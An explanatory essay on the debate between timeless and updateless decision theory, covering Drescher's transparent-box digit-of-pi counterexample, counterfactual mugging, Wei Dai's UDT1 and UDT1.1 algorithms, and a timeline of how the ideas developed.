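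Drescher (2010), in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, replied with a counterexample based on Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. In the ordinary transparent version, the predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box, and puts the money there if and only if the simulated agent takes only that box. In Drescher's version, the predictor also picks a random number i, so large that the agent cannot compute the ith digit of pi, and tells the agent what i is. The agent therefore gives the digit a 10% chance of being zero. The predictor computes the digit and fills the large box if exactly one of two things is true: the agent would take only that box on seeing the money, or the digit is zero.

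| | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent would take one box on seeing the money | Large box empty | Large box full |
| Agent would take both boxes on seeing the money | Large box full | Large box empty |

Now the agent looks and sees the million. Call its own decision C, the predictor's simulation D, and the computation of the digit E. The agent can reason as follows:

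1. The large box is full, so exactly one of the two conditions is true.
2. If C outputs "one box", then so does D, and the digit is not zero.
3. If C outputs "both boxes", then so does D, and the digit is zero.
4. Each output of C therefore settles the output of E, so by Yudkowsky's definition E depends on C.
5. A TDT agent recomputes everything that depends on C, so it treats its choice as determining the digit.

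An agent that badly wants the digit to be zero will now take both boxes to make it zero. Drescher objects that this is the wrong decision, since nobody has any choice about a digit of pi.

The agent doesn't seem to need this odd preference. If D and E both flip when the agent switches its choice, exactly one condition is still true and the large box stays full. Taking both boxes then gives $1,001,000 and taking one gives $1,000,000, so an agent that wants only money would also take both.

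Drescher explained the mistake by imagining many agents facing the problem, each with a different value of i. The digit is zero for about 10% of the one-boxers and about 10% of the two-boxers, so neither group has any influence over pi. But 90% of the one-boxers find the million, against 10% of the two-boxers. One commenter objected that he had already seen the million, and that the digit is zero for every two-boxer who sees it, so he might as well take both boxes too. Drescher answered that if the commenter were going to take both boxes, the large box would probably have been empty. This is the old argument about transparent boxes, and someone who insists on treating the visible million as fixed won't accept Drescher's answer. But that person should take both boxes for the extra $1,000, and still has no reason to think that he controls pi.

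The agent goes wrong by using its observation inconsistently. When it works out which computations depend on C, it treats the full box as a fixed fact, and only that fact connects its choice to the digit. But during surgery it recomputes the contents of the box, even though it has seen them, by the same rule that makes a TDT agent pay in Parfit's hitchhiker.

### Yudkowsky's two repairs

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two ways to complete it. One was to build a directed graph of mathematics, showing which facts make others true. Arrows would run from D and from E to the fact that exactly one of the two conditions holds, and no arrow would run from that fact back to E. Surgery on the agent's decision would then not change the digit.

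Drescher asked what "makes true" means. If it means "logically implies", it is hard to see where the arrows get their direction. Yudkowsky himself contrasted implication with causation, where earthquakes set off burglar alarms but not the reverse, although we can infer either from the other. In logic, "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A" are both equivalent to "A or B", and none of the three is the preferred form. Another commenter pointed out that a graph of implications would be full of loops, and infinite for most interesting theories, and that it wasn't clear how to define surgery on it.

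People seem to have some sense of direction in mathematics. Before anyone had proved the Taniyama conjecture, mathematicians knew that it implied Fermat's last theorem and considered the connection deep. The statement "if 2 = 1, then Fermat's last theorem is true" is equally valid, but nobody finds it interesting. Most of us would likewise say that the agent's decision affects whether exactly one condition holds, with the digit fixed, and not the other way round. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't justify this intuition. The output of D and the digit are both constants, and changing either one makes the model equally inconsistent.

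Drescher also thought that a graph of this kind would make the rest of TDT unnecessary. An agent that could reason about mathematical counterfactuals in general could ask directly whether taking one box would lead to a million dollars, without a separate causal graph. Wei Dai said this was basically the approach he had taken in his own theory. When he reread the exchange later, he still wasn't sure why TDT needed anything more.

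Yudkowsky preferred his other repair, which treats mathematical knowledge differently depending on how the agent learned it. The agent in Drescher's problem learned that exactly one condition holds by looking at a box, not by proving it. The contents of the box are a physical fact that D and E together determine, so the agent should draw them in an ordinary causal graph, with arrows from D and E. Surgery on the decision then changes D and the box but leaves E unchanged. The agent concludes that if it took both boxes, the large one would probably be empty, so it takes one.

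On this approach the agent's model has a mathematical part, where it can infer in any direction, and a physical part built on it, where arrows run only from causes to effects. To evaluate an option, the agent sets its decision in the mathematical part, works out what follows there, and then traces the effects into the physical part. Anything it has learned by observing something downstream of its decision must stay in the physical part. Yudkowsky hoped that this rule was a special case of something more elegant, but admitted that this was only a hope.

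The rule does help with another problem. Suppose a trustworthy predictor tells an agent that it and a certain Agent X will make the same move in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the predictor might have simulated the agent, seen it defect, and noticed the match. Cooperating would not change what is on the paper. But if the agent can study its own code and X's and see that their outputs must match before knowing what those outputs are, it has good reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky's principle was roughly that a correlation gives the agent control only if it arises without anyone having already computed the agent's decision. One commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that if the moves are certain to match, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. He would cooperate whatever the reason for the match, and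 an EDT agent presumably would too.

Drescher doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of mathematical knowledge. When a theorem-proving program shows that a conjecture is true, its user learns a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. A TDT agent must be able to use that fact to avoid even worse mistakes. But the predictor might simulate the universe in enough detail to prove that its laws and starting conditions lead to a million dollars being in the box, and mention this while explaining the game. Even with its eyes shut, the agent would then have the same information as before, now as a mathematical result, and could again infer the digit from its choice.

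Drescher also found the repair circular. It applies to physical facts that depend on the agent's decision, but Yudkowsky had defined dependence only between computations, and the contents of a box are not a computation. The arrows can't define it either, because the agent has to know what depends on what before it can draw them. Drescher thought that settling the matter would require solving the whole problem of counterfactual reasoning, that is, working out which facts an agent should hold fixed and which it should let vary when it supposes that it acts differently. Yudkowsky had proposed TDT as an answer to that problem.

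A commenter suggested a blunter version of the rule, under which an agent may never infer one mathematical fact from another through a physical one. Another commenter replied with a game in which following that rule costs the agent money. A hidden calculation gives a number E, which is 0, 1 or 2. The agent picks a number C, also 0, 1 or 2, and a perfect predictor has already forecast its pick. The agent wins 1, 10 or 100 if E + C leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, respectively, when divided by 3. Before choosing, the agent sees the remainder when E minus the forecast is divided by 3.

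Suppose the display shows 0. Then E equals the forecast, which equals the agent's pick. If the agent picks 0, E is 0 and it wins 1. If it picks 1, E is 1 and it wins 100, and if it picks 2, E is 2 and it wins 10. The other displays work similarly, and an agent that always picks one more than the display shows (going back to 0 after 2) wins 100 every time. An agent that can't use the display to learn about E has to guess, and wins 37 on average. The successful agent's rule affects only the display, and for each value of E, exactly one display is consistent with that rule. The agent still looks as if it were choosing the value of E, just as the agent in Drescher's problem seemed to choose a digit of pi.

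### Wei Dai's answer and a charge of begging the question

Dai answered Drescher's problem with his own theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the best rule for responding to observations without considering which observation it has actually made. He valued a zero digit at $1 billion and compared two rules, assuming that the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty.

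| Rule on seeing the million | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,900,100 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,001,000 | $1,000 | $100,101,000 |

The digit adds the same $100 million under both rules, so the agent follows the first rule and takes one box. It never uses the fact that it sees the million to link its choice to the digit, so it never concludes that it could control pi.

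Drescher thought this moved the difficulty elsewhere. Dai had described the situation as a short program that runs the agent's decision procedure, S, twice, once for the prediction and once for the real choice. Drescher wrote another version in which the predictor runs a separate procedure, S1, that happens to give the same answer as S. The same events actually happen in both versions. But if S had a different output, the prediction would change only in Dai's version, because S1's output would stay the same. An agent using Drescher's version therefore takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would.

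Drescher agreed that Dai's version was the right one but wanted to know why. A commenter replied that if two versions gave different answers, whoever posed the problem hadn't fully specified it. Drescher answered that the problem included all the physical facts and left out only what would follow from actions the agent doesn't take, which a decision theory is supposed to determine. This seems right, and it applies to both TDT and UDT.

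Dai replied that a real agent would consider every possible world program and look for those that run its code on its current inputs. This determines which version to use, provided the agent can recognise its own code wherever it appears.

### Which program is an agent running?

The economist Robin Hanson had already argued in *What Program Are You?* (2009) that an agent does not run a single, uniquely defined program. Anyone can describe a physical object as a program working on some data, but there are many ways to divide it into the two. At one extreme, everything in the universe runs the same program, the laws of physics, and objects differ only in their data. At the other, each distinct physical state is its own program with no data. A person who wants to consider "all the other instances of my program" must first choose a division, and the number of instances varies greatly with that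 choice.

A commenter on the post warned against "Complete Theory Bias", the wish for a finished theory, which can stop people from making progress on part of a problem. That is reasonable advice about research, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question. TDT gives different recommendations under different divisions, so an agent following it has to pick one.

The philosopher William MacAskill later made a related objection to functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) bases FDT on "subjunctive dependence", a link between different physical implementations of the same function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill argued that there is no real fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm.

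MacAskill's example compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical, except that it shows a minus sign when the ordinary one wouldn't and omits it when the ordinary one would show it. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator is adding the numbers and then reversing the sign, which is a different algorithm. If a minus sign marks a positive number in the foreign country, both calculators are doing the same sum. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct. He concluded that whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm also depends on how somebody chooses to interpret the predictor's outputs, so FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem is indeterminate.

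A defender of FDT replied that we need facts about which computations are running even outside decision theory. Anyone who thinks that having a mind means running the right computation needs them, and so does an agent trying to work out which of several similar observers it might be. MacAskill's objection would therefore cause trouble well beyond decision theory, though someone who rejects that view of the mind can accept this consequence. The defender also suggested treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, but conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

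The calculator example also has a simpler answer. Someone who knows how both machines work can predict either display from the other, whichever way she reads the minus sign. If the first will show 5, the second will show −5. The definition Yudkowsky gave Drescher requires only that one output let us infer the other, so an agent would not have to decide whether the two algorithms are "really" the same. But that definition also makes things the agent plainly doesn't control, such as the digit of pi, depend on its choice. Requiring the same algorithm instead leaves too much to interpretation.

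### Near-copies and imperfect predictors

Yudkowsky distinguished algorithms from computations. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its output varies with its inputs. The product 678 × 987 is a computation: its inputs are all supplied, so it has only one output. Each logical node in his graphs stands for a computation, so strictly speaking, two agents that run the same algorithm on different inputs should have different nodes.

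Even very good simulations differ from the original in small ways. Suppose the real Andy is in a room with green walls and the simulated Andy is in a room with blue ones. They receive different inputs, but we would still expect them to make the same choice. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who simulates Andy in a million rooms of every colour except green, finds that 999 of every 1,000 Andys take one box, and is 99.9% confident that the real Andy will too. If Andy were so undecided that a few neurons could tip him either way, the split might be 70 to 30.

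The predictor can ignore the colour of the walls because it doesn't affect Andy's reasoning. But if Andy knew that only the real room was green, the predictor could no longer ignore the colour, since the Andy in the green room might reason differently from the others. An agent drawing the graph therefore has to know which inputs affect a decision it hasn't yet made.

Yudkowsky faced the same issue in the chewing-gum problem. Mary works out whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman works out whether Norman should. These are different questions, but replacing each name with "I" makes them the same, so Yudkowsky gave Mary and Norman a single node, on the grounds that "in a sense they are the same computation". People can usually see the sense he meant, but a program would need a rule for how much detail to ignore. Finding that rule is Hanson's problem of dividing an agent into program and data.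 If the program ignores too little, it will find no copies of itself, and if it ignores too much, it will count people who would choose differently.

An onlooker may see a correlation between an agent's choice and a prediction that disappears from the agent's own point of view. Suppose the predictor relies on a questionnaire that Andy filled in last week, and is right 80% of the time. An onlooker should expect Andy's choice to match the prediction. But Andy knows what he wrote, and a TDT agent takes account of its own starting state before it evaluates its options. If the questionnaire contains nothing about his choice that he doesn't already know, he learns nothing more about the prediction from his choice, and has no reason to take only one box. By this argument, a TDT agent should take one box only if the predictor knows something about its decision that the agent itself does not. Drawing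 an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, labelled with an 80% success rate, would instead lead him to take one box.

If, on the other hand, dependence is all or nothing, a gradually worsening simulation must at some point stop depending on the agent's choice. A tiny change in the predictor's method could then switch the right answer from taking one box to taking two. MacAskill separately made a similar objection, that under FDT what is rational can depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world.

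### A graph with a node for the algorithm

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein tried to state the graphical approach in general terms and found two things missing. A counterpossible is a claim about what would happen if something logically impossible were true. People make such claims fairly comfortably. For example, we can imagine how the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), and the story would make sense even to someone who had seen a proof that P and NP differ. In formal logic, however, everything follows from a contradiction, so no such story is more valid than any other.

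Soares and Fallenstein use the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The graph has one node for the algorithm that both agents run. The agent performs surgery on that node, as in TDT, and cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein present this as a way to formalise UDT.

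Nobody has said how to get this graph from a description of the world. A CDT agent has to find a single node for its action among all the transistors, and this graph also requires the agent to separate algorithms from the machines that run them. The agent has to notice that its opponent is running the same algorithm even if the opponent's code is in another programming language or has been deliberately made hard to read.

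Finding exact copies would not be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The agent should draw one arrow to the opponent's move from its own algorithm and another from a random variable. With their payoffs, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. If the opponent matched it only 70% of the time, the two values would swap and it should defect. The break-even point is 75%, so the agent needs a fairly accurate figure for the correlation as well as the right arrows. Searching for copies of its code will not provide that figure.

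Even an agent that had the graph would need a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects the others. The effect is clear for an algorithm that explicitly copies the agent 80% of the time, but much less clear for one that tends to agree with the agent without referring to it, or for a second agent that decides using a rough model of the first. Soares and Fallenstein had no such rule, and they weren't sure that a satisfactory general one exists.

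Soares and Fallenstein also noticed that an agent with such a rule would not need the graph. The environment is an algorithm that contains the agent, so the agent could apply the rule to the whole environment and calculate how much utility would follow from each action. Drescher had told Yudkowsky much the same about the graph of mathematics Yudkowsky had proposed. In their second attempt, Soares and Fallenstein dropped the graph and had the agent search for formal proofs about the consequences of its actions.

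## The updateless view: choosing a policy before the evidence

A TDT agent updates on what it has observed before it compares its options. As a result, in some problems it refuses a bet that it would have accepted a few minutes earlier and loses money on average, even if it has a complete graph of what depends on its decision. UDT, the theory Wei Dai used to answer Drescher's digit-of-pi problem, skips the update and evaluates every response using the probabilities the agent started with.

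### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, posed the standard problem of this kind in *Counterfactual Mugging* in March 2009. An honest and accurate predictor of people, usually called Omega in these puzzles, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails.

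Before the toss, being an agent that pays looks like an excellent bet:

Pay: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse: $0

After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. An agent that knew about the game in advance could have bound itself to pay, for example by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused Omega. Nesov rules this out by having the agent first hear of the game after the coin has landed. He also stipulates that Omega will never come back, and that the coin would land the same way in practically every branch of a quantum multiverse, so the agent can't assume that a copy of it in another branch is collecting the prize.

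In July 2009 Yudkowsky included a version with $1,000 and $1,000,000 in a list of problems he could not solve. He thought the agent should obviously pay, because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them, but he admitted, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'". He wanted the agent to decide as if it didn't know how the coin had landed, but he had no way to express this formally.

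A causal graph shows where TDT goes wrong. The agent's computation has one arrow to its answer and another to Omega's prediction, and the money depends on the answer, the prediction and the coin. An agent that doesn't know how the coin landed averages over heads and tails, and calculates that setting its output to "pay" has an expected value of $4,950. An agent that knows the coin landed tails treats that result as part of the "rest of universe" in Yudkowsky's formula. Setting its output to "pay" still changes the prediction, but on tails the prediction doesn't affect the money, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

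The rule that makes a TDT agent pay in Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't help here, because it lets the agent recompute only what depends on its decision, and the result of the coin flip doesn't depend on it.

People later disagreed about whether TDT refuses to pay. In November 2010 a LessWrong user asked, in *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, why nobody was using its refusal as a decisive argument for UDT. Commenters replied that many people did think it a good argument, but that TDT was underspecified. Nesov thought TDT could be set up by hand to pay, while others were sceptical. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* entry describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined.

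In 2012, LessWrong contributors drew the graph both ways and found that TDT recommends paying if the coin is left open and refusing if it is fixed at tails. Under Yudkowsky's formula the agent conditions on what it knows, including how the coin landed, so an agent following the theory as he stated it refuses. He commented in August 2009 that the problem was "not in the class of problems to which my TDT corresponds". Leaving the coin open when the agent knows the result means drawing the graph as it stood before the toss, which is the step that distinguishes UDT from TDT.

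CDT and EDT agents refuse too, though they might have agreed to pay if asked earlier. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, describes a case in which Omega predicts the agent by scanning it and running a simulation. Before the scan, a CDT agent will commit itself to paying, because the commitment causes the simulation to pay as well. After the scan it won't, even if nobody has yet looked at the coin. An EDT agent that considers its choice correlated with the simulation's will commit itself at any time until it learns that the coin landed tails. Economists call such reversals dynamic inconsistency, and their usual example is someone who sets an early alarm in the evening and keeps pressing snooze in the morning.

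Yudkowsky had criticised CDT because a CDT agent expecting to meet Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to follow some other theory. By the same standard, a TDT agent expecting counterfactual muggings would also rewrite itself, so TDT is not reflectively consistent when such problems can arise.

### Dai's algorithm

Wei Dai published an algorithm that pays in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009. It treats the agent as a program and the universe as a larger program that contains it. The procedure has four steps:

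1. The agent has its own source code, S, and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. It must choose an output string Y.
2. It also has a list of world programs, P1, P2 and so on, which are the universes it might be in. Some of them call S as a subroutine. A utility function gives a value to each way in which the programs might run, and Dai calls the record of a program's run its execution history.
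3. For each possible Y, a subroutine that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" supplies a probability distribution over the execution histories, on the supposition that S returns Y when its input is X.
4. The agent calculates the expected utility of each Y from these probabilities and returns the best one.

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), wrote this out formally. If E stands for a full set of execution histories, U(E) for its utility, and M for the mathematical intuition, the agent chooses the Y that maximises

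EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over every possible E.

The choice of Y has two kinds of consequence. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y and continue running with it, which Dai calls a computational consequence. The choice also affects programs that call a different subroutine, S′, one that either always gives the same answer as S or returns only the first bit of that answer. Dai calls this a logical consequence. Logical consequences play the same role as a shared node in Yudkowsky's graphs, since they let a predictor's output depend on the agent's choice even when the predictor uses its own methods.

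The agent keeps its original probability for each world program, even if what it has seen never happens in that program. But it can ignore some programs when comparing options. If a program never calls S with input X, and nothing else in it depends on what S would return for X, it runs the same way whatever Y is, and so adds the same amount to every option's total.

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program that takes the result of the coin toss and tracks the agent's bank balance, which starts at $100. Dai made heads the losing side, but this description uses tails, as Nesov did. On tails, the program calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S answers "give $100". On heads, it calls a function that predicts what S would answer to "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The agent gives the two runs equal weight.

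| Answer to "tails" | Balance if tails | Balance if heads | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent gives Omega the $100. It has received the input "tails", but the heads run stays in the calculation because the prediction in that run depends on how S answers "tails". The table assumes a perfect predictor, while Dai leaves the predictor's accuracy to be estimated by the mathematical intuition. Paying costs $100 in one run out of two, or $50 on average, and the prize is worth $5,000 on average. The agent should pay even if the predictor isn't very good, as long as paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

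### How ordinary updating comes back

An agent that ignored evidence would lose heavily at cards, or at anything else that depends on what has already happened. Dai showed that his agent does not have this problem, using the example of an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Somebody draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Under this rule, an agent that faces the same situation many times does best by stating the true frequency of red.

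A Bayesian would start with a 5/10 probability of drawing red and update to 4/9 after seeing a red ball. Dai's agent reaches the same numbers from its fixed starting probabilities, which treat every order of the balls as equally likely. Suppose its input is "one red ball so far". The world program calls S with that input only in the half of the orders that begin with red. The agent's answer to this input affects nothing in the other half, so the agent only needs to consider the orders that begin with red. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those, so its best answer is 4/9.

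In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, and then three whites. The agent's predicted probabilities of red are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and then 0, because no red balls are left. Its total score is about −7.98. Any other order would give the same score, because all 252 possible colour sequences are equally likely, and the probabilities the agent gives to the colours in each sequence multiply to 1/252.

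Ordinary updating therefore works as a shortcut when an agent's response to an observation affects the outcome only in worlds where it makes that observation. This condition holds for the urn and most card games, but it fails in counterfactual mugging because Omega's prediction makes the agent's response to tails affect what happens when the coin lands heads.

The shortcut also fails to give the usual answer in some problems about copies. In a comment on Dai's post, Yudkowsky imagined a coin flip. If the coin lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, a googolplex of copies of you (an enormous number) wake up in green rooms and one copy wakes up in a red room. Suppose you wake up in a red room. If you think of yourself as a random pick from everyone who might be you, the coin almost certainly landed tails, since a random copy in the heads world would almost certainly see green.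 But exactly one instance of S receives the input "red room" in each world, so a UDT agent bets as if the chance of tails were still 50%. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", but he thought Dai might have solved one of his open problems.

### Two numbered copies

Six months later Dai found a mistake in his algorithm, which shows up in the following problem. Omega tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. You are number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise neither gets anything.

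The original algorithm, now known as UDT1, works out what would follow if S answered A to the input "1", which requires knowing what S would then answer to "2". If choosing A implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B, and the agent expects to win nothing either way. If each choice instead implies that the other copy makes the opposite one, both options are worth $10. The agent then has no reason to prefer either and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and might as well choose A too, so both get nothing.

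Dai had assumed that if an agent chose the best answer to each input separately, the answers would add up to the best overall rule. One of the methods he had suggested for the urn did compare whole rules, by generating random ones and keeping the best, but the algorithm itself did not. His repaired version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. It goes through every possible map from inputs to outputs, works out the expected utility of following each, and picks the best map. Only then does it look up its actual input in that map. With two inputs and two options there are four maps:

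| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps tie for first place, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. If the code picks the first of the tied maps, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition now takes a whole map f in place of a single input and output, and the agent maximises

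EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

If f* is the best map, the agent returns f*(X). It has to find f* only once, since the calculation does not use X. Dai's algorithm defines the best choice but is not a practical way to find it, because there are too many maps to compare. An agent with 20-bit observations has about a million possible inputs, so even with two possible outputs it would have to compare more than 2 to the power of a million maps.

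The wiki entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* gives another case, in which a UDT1 agent could settle for too little. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it $10 or $20. She also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent's mathematical intuition gives an 80% chance that it would choose $10 after the other result, whatever it chooses now. Then choosing $10 has an expected value of $8 and choosing $20 has an expected value of $4, so it chooses $10. It would reason the same way after the other result, which makes its prediction correct. A UDT1.1 agent compares the map "always $10" with the map "always $20" and chooses $20.

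A UDT1 agent with a suitable mathematical intuition would also do well in these cases. For the numbered copies, the intuition could include the assumptions that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and that copy 1 will choose A whatever copy 2 does. But a critic of this defence objected that somebody would have to know the solution already to write that intuition. UDT1.1 instead works out the solution from the payoffs.

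### Is it rational to pay?

Many readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* objected that the coin has landed and the game won't be repeated, so the agent is giving away $100 for nothing. One commenter replied by imagining that the coin had landed heads instead, and that Omega told you it would have given you $10,000, but it had simulated you and seen you refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails.

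Hardly anyone disputes that this is a good reason, before the toss, to want to be someone who pays. A causal theorist can accept it and still say that once the coin has landed tails, the people who don't pay are better off. The reply justifies paying at that point only to someone who already thinks that the best rule to have is also the best rule to follow in each case.

Another commenter offered a more familiar case. A lottery is selling its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most of us would pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But we also want to stay friends with Bob and have him do us more favours. And Bob would presumably have given us the winnings without first predicting whether we would repay him for a losing ticket. These differences make it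 less clear whether our intuition about Bob applies to Omega.

Threats are closer in structure to the mugging, and the wiki entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* discusses them. Alice says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, which would hurt her as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alice loses 4 from a theft and another 10 from taking revenge, and that Bob always steals from people who let it go but steals only 5% of the time from people who take revenge. Alice then loses 0.7 on average with a policy of revenge and 4 with a policy of letting it go. If Bob does steal, though, revenge only makes her worse off. Under standard game theory, she should let it go, and Bob should foresee this. Under UDT, she should take revenge, because she loses less on average with that policy.

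Some people try to justify paying without giving up updating. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent in enough detail, then an agent who hears "the coin landed tails" might be the simulation, running in a world where the coin landed heads. If the agent gives this a 50% chance and cares about the money the real agent receives, paying has a 50% chance of earning $10,000 and a 50% chance of losing $100, so even a CDT agent would pay. This argument works if Omega runs a realistic simulation, but not if it predicts the agent from a mathematical proof or from a model too rough for the agent to mistake itself for.

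In a symmetrical version of the game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. Agents who pay on both sides always end up with $9,900 and agents who refuse on both sides get nothing, so paying wins in every world, not just on average. But an agent can pay in this game and still refuse in Nesov's. If it believes its answers on the two sides match, it expects paying in the symmetrical game to bring it money in the world it is actually in, whereas in Nesov's game it would receive the money only if the coin had landed the other way.

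Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an agent should care about that world. UDT's utility function covers the histories of all the world programs, and the agent never reduces the weight of any of them. UDT cannot represent an agent that cares about both outcomes before the toss but only about the tails world after seeing the coin, because that agent's preferences change over time. Dai made a related point about indexical values, which refer to "me", "here" or "now", as selfish values do. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that UDT "solves" the problem of indexical values only by assuming that the agent has none, and that humans seem to have them. If an agent has the kind of utility function UDT requires, simple arithmetic shows that it should pay, but this gives a selfish person no reason to adopt that utility function.

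Another objection is that some other predictor might reward the opposite behaviour. A commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise plays Omega's game. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

Nesov's defenders answered that the agent has met Omega, not No-mega. But a UDT agent isn't supposed to use that fact to rule out worlds where its answer to Omega matters, and No-mega's world is one of them. Another reply was that a predictor who rewards people for paying Omega is about as likely as one who rewards them for refusing, so the two cancel out. That seems reasonable for invented predictors. But it means UDT's advice depends on the agent's starting probabilities, including the probabilities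 of beings it will never meet, and the agent can't correct these later by observing which beings exist.

### Did TDT's difficulties lead to UDT?

UDT gets right a problem that TDT gets wrong, which makes it natural to assume that Dai developed it in response to TDT's failures. The dates, most of them from Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, suggest otherwise:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
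| March 2006 | Dai sends an early version of his idea to the everything-list, a mailing list |
| May 2006 | Drescher publishes his book *Good and Real* |
| 19 March 2009 | Nesov introduces counterfactual mugging |
| July 2009 | Yudkowsky says that he has no general theory that pays |
| 13 August 2009 | Dai publishes UDT1 |
| 19 August 2009 | Yudkowsky publishes *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* |
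| 18 February 2010 | Dai publishes UDT1.1 |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky's full paper on TDT appears |

When Dai published UDT1, Yudkowsky had described what TDT could do but not how it worked. *Towards a New Decision Theory* opens by saying that there is little hope Yudkowsky will publish TDT soon, so Dai will build an alternative from ideas on the forum and some of his own. Yudkowsky replied that treating a decision as the output of a logical program was also the key insight behind TDT. Dai asked why he hadn't mentioned this before, since it would have saved people a lot of guessing. With the first version of UDT, Dai had thus reached TDT's main idea partly independently.

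Dai had come to the updateless view from a different set of questions. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) has ten entries, including Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, logical uncertainty, and how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist. The first is Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what someone should believe when she wakes up and can't remember whether she has been woken before. The list doesn't include counterfactual mugging or any failure of TDT. In 2023 he wrote that he had started thinking in an updateless direction because of anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about what people can infer from existing as one particular observer among many.

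Counterfactual mugging influenced the theory through Nesov, who had been arguing for months for deciding without updating and designed the problem to show where this works well. Dai credited Nesov with this solution and said his own contribution was to understand it and explain it more clearly. Drescher pointed out that his book contains a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that finds the large box empty should still leave the $1,000 behind. Drescher too had argued for using the original probabilities of a random event after learning its result.

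Academic philosophers had related ideas. According to the timeline's notes, David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies, and in 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's. The timeline also lists a 2007 blog post by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Joshua Von Korff, who had devised a rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion. According to a comment on Nesov's post, Von Korff had also come up with counterfactual mugging.

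TDT's difficulties better explain why people moved to UDT once both theories were available. By late 2010, forum users saw the mugging as a good reason to prefer UDT if they had to choose. But it was only one of three problems Yudkowsky had listed in July 2009, and UDT did not solve the other two.

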